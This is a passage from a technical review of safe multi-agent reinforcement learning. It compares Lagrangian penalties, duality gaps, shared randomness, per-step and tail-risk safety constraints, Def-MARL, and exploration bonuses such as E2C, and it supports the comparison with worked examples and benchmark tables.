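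3. Each agent estimates how well each of its actions serves the target, given its teammates' current policies, and makes the better ones more likely.

At the end, the program outputs the policy from a randomly chosen iteration that targeted reward. This method has no duality gap, but it does have an error called the advantage gap, which is the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the individual agents' advantages. The gap is zero only if the agents' contributions simply add up. In the go-or-stay game the difference can be as large as 1, the whole reward, so the method guarantees nothing there. It would still work, because both kinds of update push the robots' probabilities closer together, and small steps would bring them to about 0.293.

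Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches on two small games. In each, two agents choose between actions A and B at every step. The discount factor is 0.5, so a score of 1 at every step adds up to 2.

In the first game, the agents earn 1 whenever they choose the same action, but both AA and BB must occur at least a sixteenth of the time. Independent agents do best if each chooses A with probability ¼, or each with probability ¾, for a return of 1.25. If they could coordinate using a shared coin flip, the return would be 2, a gap of 0.75. The Lagrangian method switches between "always A" and "always B", each of which breaks one of the constraints. The algorithm without multipliers settles on choosing A with probability close to ¼. It met both constraints after about 2,500 iterations in simulations with five different starting policies.

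In the second game, only AA earns reward, and the agents must match at least 90% of the time. Always choosing A maximises both reward and matching, and the Lagrangian method finds this solution in one iteration. The other algorithm can fail if the agents' probabilities of choosing A initially add up to 1. For example, if one agent chooses A 20% of the time and the other 80%, each moves towards its partner's usual choice at the same rate, so they pass through 30% and 70% and end at 50% each. They then match only half the time, and neither can raise that rate alone.

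| Algorithm | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | never within the constraints | optimal after one iteration |
| Without multipliers | close to optimal from suitable starts | never within the constraints if the probabilities start at a sum of 1 |

The failure in the second game is more fragile than the one in the first. The agents stay on the path to 50% only if their estimates are exact, as Chen and colleagues assume. The noise of ordinary training would push them off it, but they might then settle on BB, which is safe and earns nothing.

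### A theorem that seems to disagree

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), claim to prove strong duality for teams. They assume that each agent randomises independently of the others, "without any common randomness". They make the same assumption in an earlier version of the theorem, in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023).

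The go-or-stay game contradicts this version of the theorem. It has finitely many actions and bounded costs, and staying out satisfies the constraint by a margin, yet the gap is 0.414. The proof lets each agent pick its whole policy at random, independently of the others, before the first step. It then wrongly applies a theorem that requires the set of such choices to be convex. The set is not convex, because independent agents can't choose "both go" half the time and "both stay" half the time, even though this is an average of two permitted choices.

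The version of Khan and Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs* published in December 2023 changes the policy class. The team now makes a single random draw that fixes every agent's policy for the whole episode. These joint draws form a convex set, and the theorem holds. In the go-or-stay game, the draw is the shared coin, the best reward is 0.5, and the gap disappears. The published theorem and Chen and colleagues' counterexample are both correct, because the theorem applies to teams with shared randomness and the counterexample applies to teams without it, including those trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO.

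### Coins, clocks and messages

Agents can share randomness without communicating if, before deployment, they all store the same list of pseudorandom numbers and then read off the next one at each step. Neely (2013) proposed this in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization via Correlated Scheduling* for agents who each see different events and must keep average penalties within limits, such as power-limited sensors that report to a common receiver. He showed that correlating their decisions through a commonly known sequence is optimal.

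In the go-or-stay game, a shared coin also makes the good policy stable. If both robots go on heads and stay on tails, the cost equals the budget and λ stops changing. On heads, each robot's partner will certainly go, so each gains by going. On tails, the partner will certainly stay, so at any positive λ each gains by staying. But the robots may not learn to use the coin, and could still end up going on both heads and tails.

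Agents can sometimes coordinate using only a shared clock. Chen and colleagues consider only policies that don't change over time. In their first game, agents who can count steps could choose A on even steps and B on odd ones, earning the full 2 and meeting both constraints without any randomness. Any other signal that all the agents observe, such as a traffic light, could serve the same purpose. Gaps should therefore be smaller in long episodes, where a team can spread its cost over many steps, than in a single decision.

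A designer can also reuse the policies that the Lagrangian method produces. In the first game, "always A" and "always B" each fail, but a team that picks one of them at random for each episode earns 2 and meets both constraints on average. The designer would need to save both checkpoints and make sure every agent loads the same one. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs* suggests another option, training policies that take the multipliers as an input. If every agent received the same λ while acting, and λ kept moving above and below 1, the two robots would alternate in unison between going and staying.

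Messages can do the same job if they arrive before the agents act, because one robot can toss a coin and tell the other the result. Co2PO's blackboard could carry such a signal, and so could the base actions that DeCOM's agents share. Unlike a shared coin, messages can also pass on what an agent has seen.

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) shows that when networks approximate the agents' policies, the error in the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual errors. Larger networks can reduce that error, but they don't remove the two robots' loss of 0.414, which occurs even when each robot can represent its probability exactly.

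All of these remedies keep the cost within the budget only on average. When the coin lands heads, the robots always close the corridor.

### How large the gap is in practice

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on the two small games and a grid-world. No one appears to have published a measurement of the duality gap on the standard benchmarks, including the speed and MultiGoal tasks.

On the speed tasks, the duality gap is probably small. A robot can slow down gradually, so the team doesn't have to choose between going and staying. If each agent observes the speed of the shared body, the agents can also use it to coordinate, and since each episode allows up to 25 steps over the limit, they can use up that budget without randomizing. If MAPPO-Lagrangian is too cautious on these tasks, the duality gap is unlikely to be the reason.

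Tasks in which incurring a cost helps only if several agents do it together, such as moving a heavy package through a narrow space, are better candidates. A duality gap does not explain why the soldiers in the StarCraft battle hid at high λ, because winning was better at every λ. But the threshold effect may have helped keep them hidden, since a soldier who attacks alone is likely to die without winning the battle.

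The gap is hard to compute for such tasks because the dual value requires solving the penalised problem exactly. A simpler test would be to train the same team with and without a shared random number as an input, and compare the returns it achieves while satisfying the constraints. If the shared number raised the return, independent draws had been reducing it. The gap might be small if the return stayed the same, but the agents might also not have learned to use the number.

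## The view that safety should be required at every step, not on average

A shared coin keeps the two robots in the go-or-stay game within their budget, but does so by closing the corridor in half of all episodes. Some researchers see this as a reason to reject average budgets altogether. A team can meet an average budget of 25 per episode even if one episode in 40 has a cost of 1,000, as long as the others have none. An average also doesn't distinguish states where the team is at risk from states where it can no longer avoid a violation.

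These researchers mostly find the usual penalties too lax. But some also report that penalties make teams overly cautious when the designer wants no violations, which is much closer to Patel and Truong's complaint.

### What a discounted budget guarantees

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks in which a function C(x) measures how far a state x is past a safety limit. C is positive in unsafe states and can be negative in safe ones. If training succeeds, the usual penalty, here λC, ensures only that

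E[ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ C(xₜ) ] ≤ 0

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted average of C over the states the team visits, with the most weight on early states. With a discount factor of 0.96, the first 25 steps carry 64% of the weight.

Because C can be negative, safe states offset unsafe ones in the average. Suppose C is −1 in nine tenths of the visited states and 9 in the remaining tenth. The average is zero, so the constraint holds even though the violations are large and frequent.

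Tabas and colleagues keep the Lagrangian method and change only what λ multiplies.

- To limit the probability of a violation, they penalise I[C ≥ α] − δ, where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of I is the share of time the team spends at or beyond α, so the constraint keeps that share to at most δ.
- To limit severity, they penalise [C − α]₊ − δ, where the brackets turn negative values into zero. This limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of C over the worst fraction 1 − β of states. The guarantee is CVaR ≤ α + δ/(1 − β).

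In the example, the worst tenth of states has a CVaR of 9. With α at 0, a designer who wants that CVaR to be at most 2 would set δ to 0.2. The bound is tightest when α is the level that C exceeds in exactly the worst fraction of states. No one knows that level in advance, so Tabas and colleagues estimated it from a trial run.

Neither version limits the chance that an episode contains a violation. With δ = 0.1, a team could spend a tenth of every episode beyond the limit. In the speed tasks, the ordinary cost already works like the first version, because it counts only the steps above the speed threshold. The criticism of the usual penalty therefore applies more to tasks with a graded C than to these benchmarks.

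Tabas and colleagues tested both versions on two agents whose targets lay outside the safe region. When the aim was to limit CVaR, the original penalty made the agents overly conservative, so they took little risk but earned less reward. In this task, keeping the average of C at zero was stricter than the tail limit the designer wanted. Tuning λ better would not have helped, because the agents were meeting the wrong constraint. The task was very simple, however.

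### Budgeting for the worst episodes

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies CVaR to the total future cost. In its method, WCMASAC, the cost critic learns the whole distribution of that cost instead of its mean. The multiplier then weights the average cost over the worst fraction ω of outcomes, which is the ordinary expected cost when ω = 1.

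The worst outcomes are, on average, at least as bad as outcomes overall, so a tail limit permits fewer policies for the same budget, and the best permitted return cannot rise. Yet WCMASAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six speed tasks in the study.

Much of the gain probably comes from the bonus that Liu and colleagues' learner gives agents for varied behaviour, rather than from the tail limit. They also ran a version that gives this bonus but limits expected cost, and it too beat both standard methods on all six tasks.

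The tail limit lowered the average cost in most tasks compared with that version. But the method is meant to improve the worst episodes, and an average can't show whether it did. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the limit from nearly all outcomes to the worst 1%, safety improved and reward fell.

The theory also assumes that the riskiest joint action consists of each agent's own riskiest action. Two robots carrying a tray violate this assumption. The tray stays level if both step left or both step right, but falls if they step in different directions, so neither step is risky in itself.

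### Why a multiplier struggles with a budget of zero

A tail limit still allows some violations. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, want none. The obvious approach is an ordinary budget of zero, but the update for the multiplier then becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η J_C)

Since J_C is never negative, λ never decreases. Every violation during training raises it permanently, including those the team makes before it has learned anything. The gradient of the penalty grows with λ, so later updates become large and erratic.

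This explains how a team could become too cautious, but only when the budget is zero, as in one of Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft experiments. λ can fall again when the budget is positive, as in Patel and Truong's speed tasks.

### How Def-MARL works

Zhang and colleagues' method, Def-MARL, measures performance by a task loss (reward with its sign reversed), such as the distance from a goal.

1. The designer supplies a safety function h, computed from what an agent observes. It is positive when the agent is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. The team's safety value, V_h, is the highest h that any agent will reach at any future step. The requirement is V_h ≤ 0, so safe moments can't make up for an unsafe one.
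2. Let V_l be the total task loss still to come. The method introduces an extra number z as a cap on this loss, and looks for the smallest z at which some policy satisfies both V_h ≤ 0 and V_l ≤ z. This is called the epigraph form of the problem. It has the same solution as the original, because the smallest possible cap is the loss of the best safe policy.
3. Both conditions hold exactly when max(V_h, V_l − z) ≤ 0. In training, the program draws many values of z at random, and the agents learn to make this maximum as small as possible for each one. Their policies take z as an input and use MAPPO's clipped updates.
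4. At each step, the program subtracts the loss just incurred from z. The cap therefore always refers to the rest of the episode.
5. When the agents act, each one searches for its own value, zᵢ. This is the smallest cap at which its safety critic predicts that it will stay safe. The critic uses only the agent's own observations and messages from its neighbours.
6. Agents in contact compare their values and adopt the largest, so the agent in most danger decides how much loss the team accepts. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same z as a central search, provided that no two values of z lead to the same task loss.

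Suppose a robot has three options. It can wait (V_h = −0.5, V_l = 10), go around an obstacle (V_h = −0.1, V_l = 6), or cut through a gap that is too narrow (V_h = 0.4, V_l = 4). The table gives max(V_h, V_l − z) for each option, and the robot picks the option with the lowest value.

| Cap z | Wait | Go around | Cut through | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | cut through |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | go around |
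| 12 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | wait |

Of these three caps, 6 is the smallest that leads to a safe choice, so the robot goes around. A cap of 12 is also safe, but the robot would wait unnecessarily.

Like λ, z sets the balance between safety and performance. But the formula subtracts z instead of multiplying by it, so a large z doesn't inflate the gradient. The agents also choose z again at every step, based on how much danger they are in.

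### Eight simulated tasks

In six of the eight test tasks, three agents move around a plane with obstacles. Depending on the task, they must reach assigned goals, cover unassigned ones, spread out around a circle or along a line, pass through a narrow corridor, or cover goals while staying connected. In the other two, the agents control the joints of a half-cheetah, or of a coupled pair, that must run fast without hitting a moving wall.

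The baselines included a fixed penalty with a weight of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with λ starting at 1 or 5. Zhang and colleagues note that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code uses a learning rate of 0.0000001 for λ, so λ hardly moves from its starting value. These two versions were therefore close to fixed penalties too. A third version of MAPPO-Lagrangian used a learning rate of 0.003.

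On the six plane tasks, 97.9% to 99.0% of Def-MARL's agents stayed safe for the whole episode. Teams with a penalty weight of 0.02 or a λ of 1 generally had low task losses but frequent violations. Teams with a penalty weight of 0.5 or a λ of 5 were about as safe as Def-MARL but had much higher losses. In the corridor task, Def-MARL's agents covered all three goals, the lightly penalised teams left one agent behind, and the heavily penalised teams ignored the goals. The heavily penalised teams were over-conservative, since Def-MARL was about as safe and still covered every goal.

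No baseline setting did well on every task, and the version with the higher learning rate was unstable in training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the Lagrangian method with Def-MARL's worst-moment measure of safety on one task, which makes the comparison closer. At the lowest of three learning rates for λ, the agents were unsafe. At the other two, training was unstable and the final loss was much higher than Def-MARL's.

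But Def-MARL also has sensitive settings. The designer has to choose the range from which training draws z, and this range differs between tasks. In the goal-covering task, doubling the range's upper limit raised the loss by 41% without making the agents safer, while cutting the limit to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 99.0% to 93.8%. Agents also keep a safety margin to allow for errors in the critic. On the line task, going from no margin to the largest one raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% but also raised the loss by 25%, so the designer still has to decide how much performance to give up for safety.

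The safety rates are also measured per agent. If 2.1% of agents in teams of three are unsafe, as many as 6.3% of episodes could contain a violation. When Zhang and colleagues ran a policy trained with eight agents on 512, it kept 99.5% of the 512 safe, which still leaves two or three unsafe agents per episode. In these tests each agent used its own zᵢ, and the rate rose to 99.9% when agents compared values. The method aims for zero violations, but its guarantee holds only if training finds the exact optimum.

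### Drones in a corridor

Zhang and colleagues also flew Def-MARL on small Crazyflie drones. They compared it with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few moves ahead using a known model of the drones' motion. Three drones had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, from 16 starting positions.

| Method | Success in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% |
| Central planner | 0% |
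| Central planner, goals assigned in advance | 87.5% |
| Separate planners, goals assigned in advance | 62.5% |

Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine flights with seven drones. In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. With Def-MARL, they lost sight of it for 86 steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner were safe in every flight, while the separate planners were safe in 44%.

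The flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but 16 clean flights are weak evidence of very high reliability. A team that failed on one flight in ten would still have an 18% chance of completing all 16 without a failure. No penalty-trained team flew, so the flights can't be used to compare penalties with multipliers.

### States from which a team can stay safe

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it has not broken a safety rule yet, but it will hit the wall even if it brakes fully. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, argue that agents should learn to recognise such states, because pursuing reward in them makes no sense.

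A standard cost critic predicts costs under the current policy, so the high cost it predicts for the car could mean that a crash is unavoidable or only that the policy brakes badly. Li and Azizan try to find the controlled invariant set, the states from which the agents can stay safe forever if they act well. To do this, they give each agent two policies, one for safety and one for the task.

1. The program scores each state by the smallest safety margin that will occur if all agents follow their safety policies from there, with later margins discounted. If the score is zero or more, the team stays safe.
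2. The agents take turns, in random order, to improve their safety policies. Each picks the action that leads to the highest score, given what its teammates currently do. With five agents and ten actions each, this means checking 50 actions per state instead of 100,000 combinations.
3. The states that score zero or more form the current safe set.
4. Outside this set, the task policies copy the safety policies, so the team tries only to get back to safety.
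5. Inside it, the agents take turns to pick the most rewarding action among those that keep the team in the set.

Li and Azizan prove that, with finite numbers of states and actions, the safe set never shrinks and every agent inside it always has a permitted action. They also prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the return by being the only one to switch to another permitted action.

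Such an equilibrium can be far from the best policy. Suppose two robots can lift a load safely together, but the load tips over if only one lifts. If neither is lifting, neither can safely start alone, so doing nothing is an equilibrium. The search for the safe set has the same weakness, because agents that improve one at a time may miss states that only a joint change would make safe. Li and Azizan acknowledge that their set may be smaller than the true one, and their agents give up reward in the states it leaves out. Both effects would make a team over-conservative even without a penalty.

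The practical version, MADAC, uses neural networks for continuous actions. It can't list the permitted actions, so it brings back a Lagrange multiplier for each agent to discourage actions that leave the safe set. The proof doesn't cover this version. Li and Azizan report that MADAC earned much higher rewards than existing methods on safe multi-agent benchmarks, with fewer violations.

### Budgets that must hold in every episode

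Some limits apply to the total over a single episode, rather than to each step or to an average over many episodes. A battery has a fixed charge, and a team that uses too much today can't make up for it by using less tomorrow. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, study such limits in a simulated mobile network with three base stations and 20 users. An episode lasts 10,000 steps. Each station may be on for at most 60% of them, and each user may switch stations at most 149 times. The two limits interact, because a user can switch only if the new station is on and chooses to serve that user.

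The study compares two ways of pricing these budgets. Both subtract the prices from a reward that all agents share. The Lagrangian method updates each price μ once per episode, with a step size s:

μ ← max(0, μ + s × (average use per step − allowance per step))

The Lyapunov method updates a running total Z, called a virtual queue, at every step of the episode:

Z ← max(0, Z + use in this step − allowance per step)

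Z itself serves as the penalty weight, and it resets to zero at the start of each episode. The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system stays stable. Here the function is ½Z², and limiting its growth limits how far a team can exceed its allowance.

Both rules keep a running total of overuse, so they differ mainly in speed. A multiplier applies from the first step of an episode but takes many episodes to learn, while a queue starts at zero and responds within the episode. If a station stays on with an allowance of 0.6, the queue Z grows by 0.4 per step. If being on is worth 1,000, a controller that considers only the current step will leave the station on for 2,500 steps before the penalty outweighs the benefit. In a short episode, the energy would run out before then. Agents trained over whole episodes can learn to react earlier because they observe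 Z.

Jeong and colleagues score a team by how much data its users receive and how evenly, in blocks of 1,000 steps. Scores are negative, and higher is better. An outage is a step in which every station is off. The table shows one of the four reward designs in the study. In the last two columns, the energy price is 8Z instead of Z.

| Setting | Multiplier: score | Outage | Queue: score | Outage | Queue × 8: score | Outage |
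|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −25.8 | 7.3% | −23.0 | 9.0% | −21.8 | 5.3% |
| Stations on for at most 50% | −24.9 | 7.3% | −28.0 | 17.2% | −22.5 | 8.4% |
| Episodes of 2,000 steps | −23.4 | 5.4% | −25.4 | 16.4% | −23.7 | 8.3% |

Under standard conditions, the multiplier and the plain queue are too close to separate statistically. The plain queue did worse with tighter budgets and shorter episodes, as expected from the delay in its penalty weight, and multiplying that weight by eight removed most of the difference. The queues needed only ten training episodes, compared with 70 to 100 for the multipliers, not counting the extra runs needed to find a good scale.

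The multiplier teams left 7% to 13% of their energy allowance unused, while the queue teams used nearly all of theirs. In the standard setting, the scaled queue also scored significantly higher than the multiplier, so the multiplier team was over-conservative by the definition used here. In short episodes, the multiplier team scored about the same as the scaled queue team despite leaving energy unused, and it had fewer outages.

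Neither method wins on violations. In the main tests, the program blocked any action that would exceed a remaining budget, so no team could break one. Without this block, at least 96% of episodes broke some budget under every learned method. Each episode has 23 budgets, so this rate can be high even if each budget usually holds. If each one held 87% of the time, independently of the others, all 23 would hold in only 4% of episodes. Still, the result shows that a penalty on average use guarantees little about any one episode.

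### When a stricter rule is the wrong rule

A designer has to provide more for a per-step requirement than for a budget. In Def-MARL, each agent must be able to compute the safety function from its own observations and its neighbours' messages. The speed tasks indicate only whether the robot was too fast. A designer could turn this signal into a safety function, but the agents could not tell from it how close they were to the limit. If the danger comes from a teammate that an agent can't observe, as in Patel and Truong's narrow gap, a per-step rule doesn't supply the missing information.

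The team also needs a safe path from its starting state. Without one, no value of z satisfies Def-MARL's safety condition. Li and Azizan's method handles this case better because agents outside the safe set try to limit the damage. But both methods assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. If a gust of wind could push a drone into a wall from anywhere in a room, no policy could rule out a collision, and the designer would have to accept some probability of one. Tabas and colleagues make this point, calling safety at all times too difficult in random systems and in some cases too conservative.

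For other tasks, a per-step rule is a poor fit. When operating a base station, for example, no single step is unsafe, and only the total matters. A hard limit on the total can become a per-step rule if the agents keep track of how much of it remains and never let that amount fall below zero. A limit on the average over many episodes can't be converted this way, because one episode may exceed the limit as long as others stay far enough below it.

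The choice of rule also determines which teams count as too cautious. Patel and Truong's MAPPO-Lagrangian team on the six-agent half-cheetah was over-conservative under a budget of 25, but it still broke the speed limit about twice per episode. Under a rule that forbids any violation, the same team would not have been cautious enough.

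## The view that exploration must be rewarded directly

In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024), Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues' main objection to constrained training is that a team can't learn to value a joint behaviour it has never tried. They argue that constraints limit exploration, and that this hurts teams more than single agents because cooperative behaviour is harder to discover. Their method, E2C, keeps the penalty and adds a reward for exploring.

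### How agents explore and what a penalty changes

A policy-gradient agent explores by drawing its actions at random. For a robot's joint, the policy network typically outputs an average force and a spread, and the agent draws a force from a bell curve around that average. Training makes successful actions more likely, so the draws usually become less varied over time. Many methods slow this down with an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective:

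H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. But random actions don't guarantee varied experience. An agent that steps left or right at random is typically only about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps.

A penalty does the most harm where cooperation is rare. Suppose three rovers earn a reward only when all are near the same rock, and each is there on 10% of steps, independently of the others. All three are there on 0.1% of steps. If a collision penalty makes each rover visit the rock half as often, they meet there one eighth as often.

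Until the rovers succeed, the reward advantage of every action is close to zero, and the combined advantage reduces to −λA_C. The rovers then learn only to avoid cost, most easily by not moving. Aydeniz and colleagues report this in two of their tasks, where agents under the standard penalty would "remain still to avoid collisions". An agent that approaches alone also gains nothing, for the same reason that a robot in the go-or-stay game gains from going only if its partner goes with probability above λ/(1 + λ).

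### How E2C rewards new observations

E2C builds on MAPPO-Lagrangian. It gives each agent a bonus for observations that differ from its earlier ones in the same episode. This raises the entropy of the agent's observations rather than its actions. E2C estimates novelty in one of two ways.

- **Counting.** In simple tasks, the program groups similar observations together. The bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has had that observation in the episode, so a fourth visit earns a quarter as much as the first.
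- **Nearest neighbours.** In tasks with more detailed observations, the bonus is log(D + 1). D is the distance from the new observation to the k-th closest earlier one, with k set to 5 or 10. An agent that stands still soon has a D of almost zero and earns almost nothing.

The bonus enters training differently in each group of tasks. For robots with several joints, the program adds 0.3 times the bonus to the task reward. In small navigation games, Aydeniz and colleagues found that the bonus alone was enough. In the rover tasks, the program multiplies the bonus by the value of the site the rover is observing.

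This multiplication puts information about the task into the bonus. A rover gets extra credit for finding a valuable site even if too few teammates are there to earn the team reward. Some of E2C's gain in the rover tasks may therefore come from this information rather than from wider exploration.

### One limit for the team or one for each agent

Aydeniz and colleagues test E2C with two kinds of constraint. With individual constraints, each agent has its own cost, limit and multiplier, and estimates its cost advantage from local information. With a team constraint, the agents share one cost, limit and multiplier, and the cost estimates use information from all agents. The team version is the kind of shared penalty that Patel and Truong blame for excess caution. Aydeniz and colleagues favour it because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail.

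For a fair comparison, each individual limit equals the team limit divided by the number of agents. The team constraint is still looser. With four agents and a team limit of 20, each agent may incur a cost of at most 5 under individual limits, but the team limit allows one agent to incur 14 if the others incur 2 each.

Their theoretical result concerns how much the team's cost can rise in one update. It adapts the bound that Gu and colleagues proved for individual costs:

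new cost ≤ old cost + L + ν × (sum of the changes in the agents' policies)

L is the estimated effect of one agent's policy change while its teammates keep their old policies. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the policy changes, and ν has the same form as the constant in Gu and colleagues' bound.

As stated, the bound is false if the teammates change too. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever agent 2 moves and 0 otherwise, and agent 2's probability of moving rises from 0.50 to 0.51. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost rises from 5 to 5.1. If L refers to agent 1, which has not changed, L is zero and the bound permits a rise of only 0.036. The bound can hold when a single agent changes, but it doesn't show that team constraints are safer than individual ones, and it doesn't involve exploration.

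### What "up to 50%" compares

The experiments cover three groups of tasks, with ten runs per method.

- In the rover tasks, between 6 and 10 rovers must avoid collisions while several of them observe a site at once. The number needed is the coupling factor.
- In three navigation games, three cooperating agents face a learning adversary and must avoid collisions.
- In two locomotion tasks, agents control parts of one robot in a corridor. One is Gu and colleagues' Ant task, and in the other a half-cheetah must keep away from moving bombs.

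The headline claim that E2C reduces unsafe behaviour "by up to 50%" comes from the rover tasks, where E2C earned about as much reward as plain MAPPO at half the cost. Plain MAPPO ignores cost, so any working penalty should lower the cost by comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that E2C is safer than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The cost limits in these tasks were also loose, ranging from 20 to 75 per episode for the whole team. An episode lasted at most 80 steps, so the loosest limit allowed an average cost of almost 1 per step.

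The conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), repeats the 50% claim but reports results for only two navigation games. Both variants of E2C earned more reward than the constrained baseline in these games, and the team variant did best in one of them.

### Separating the bonus from the team constraint

A rover experiment with individual constraints better isolates the effect of the bonus. It compares E2C to MAPPO-Lagrangian with and without an ordinary entropy bonus on actions, using six rovers and a coupling factor of 2 or 4.

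With a coupling factor of 2 and a strict limit of 2, the version that encouraged random actions did worst. It kept breaking the limit, so its multipliers kept growing. The version with no entropy bonus had a slightly lower cost than E2C but earned far less reward. Aydeniz and colleagues report that E2C satisfied its constraints, so the version with no entropy bonus was over-conservative. With a coupling factor of 4 and a looser limit, the two baselines had similar costs, and E2C earned more reward than either.

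This is good evidence that something in the bonus helps a penalised team, but it doesn't separate the effect of the sites' value from that of novelty. The effect of the team constraint is harder to isolate because one combination is missing.

| | No observation bonus | Observation bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Individual constraints | tested | tested |
| Team constraint | not tested | tested |

When both versions had the bonus, the team constraint did better with larger groups of rovers. In two navigation games, keep away and predator–prey, the kind of constraint made no significant difference. Because no team-constrained version was tested without the bonus, the results can't show whether a team constraint helps by itself. One shared multiplier was still compatible with high reward.

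### When novelty leads to a hazard

An agent that earns a bonus for new observations may earn one for falling into a hole it hasn't seen before. With the bonus weight written as ψ and the novelty advantage as A_N, the combined advantage becomes

A = A_R + ψA_N − λA_C

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 0, a novelty advantage of 2 and a penalty λA_C of 0.4. With the novelty bonus weighted at ψ = 0.3, the total is +0.2, so the update encourages an action that it would have discouraged without the bonus. This change of sign contradicts the claim by Aydeniz and colleagues that such bonuses change the size of the gradient and not its direction.

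E2C relies on the multiplier, which rises until the penalty outweighs the exploration bonus. The agents can resume exploring once the team meets its limit. This limits the average cost in the long run, but it doesn't prevent the first visits to a hazard. The bonus formula also doesn't include cost, so the agents are rewarded for novelty even while the team is over its limit.

Other researchers restrict exploration by its expected cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, warn that exploration without a cost constraint can lead a single agent into risky areas. Their method shifts the agent's average action towards higher estimated reward, but shortens the shift if the predicted cost would otherwise exceed the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 7 and each unit of shift adds 2 to that cost, the largest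 permitted shift is 1.5. The method depends on good cost estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't control cost effectively early in training, when those estimates are poor.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents a single-agent method that stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them, the reverse of a novelty bonus. The extra cost is meant to keep the agent from underestimating the danger. Replacing it with a fixed constant gave worse results.

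Novelty bonuses can also harm a team when there is no hazard. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, note that when one agent explores, its teammates may learn from the resulting failure that cooperation doesn't work. Their method keeps novelty and task reward separate. Each agent has a target for how much novelty to collect, and the method trains on the smaller of two values, the agent's expected surplus over that target and the action's task advantage. Novelty therefore can't make up for an action that is bad for the task. The method doesn't include safety costs, but the same idea could stop novelty from making up for danger.

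### A guarantee for one agent

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, treat exploration as the whole objective. Their agent has no task. It tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible over all pairs of states and actions while it keeps to a constraint. Write H for the entropy of these visits and R for the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. The method minimises

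−H + β (max(0, R))²

The weight β is fixed, so the program doesn't learn a multiplier. It estimates how often the agent visits each pair and gives rare pairs a higher artificial reward. A pair that accounts for 1% of visits gets a reward of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6, while one that accounts for 20% gets 1.6. If the agent is over the limit, the program also subtracts a penalty proportional to the excess. It then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update.

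Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within any chosen error ε of the best possible entropy, with an expected constraint violation of at most ε. Earlier guarantees covered only an average over the policies from training, so cautious policies could offset ones that violated the constraints. The number of episodes the proof requires grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many.

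In a grid-world test, the method was within 0.01 of satisfying the constraint at 92% of late checkpoints. The figure was 51% for a method with a learned multiplier, whose policies oscillated around the limit. Raising β well beyond what was needed mainly slowed training and hardly changed the final entropy.

The proof assumes strong duality and a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes that the possible patterns of visits form a convex set, so that learning cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Chen and colleagues showed that this set is not convex when agents draw their actions independently. The guarantee could therefore cover a team run by one central controller, but not a team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian or E2C.

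Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, study independent agents whose objectives can include exploration. They prove only that training reaches a first-order stationary point, which could be a saddle like the one in the go-or-stay game. They note that finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

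### Measuring where a team has been

Patel and Truong's main evidence about exploration is early return, the average return at checkpoints over the first million training steps. The figures below are means over the four speed tasks.

| Method | Early return |
|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1,221 |
| HAPPO (no constraint) | 1,124 |
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 1,023 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 881 |
| MACPO | 622 |

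The two constrained baselines earned less reward than the unconstrained methods. But Co2PO earned more than both unconstrained methods despite having a penalty, so a lighter penalty can't explain its whole lead. Co2PO also used a higher learning rate than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and that alone could speed up early progress.

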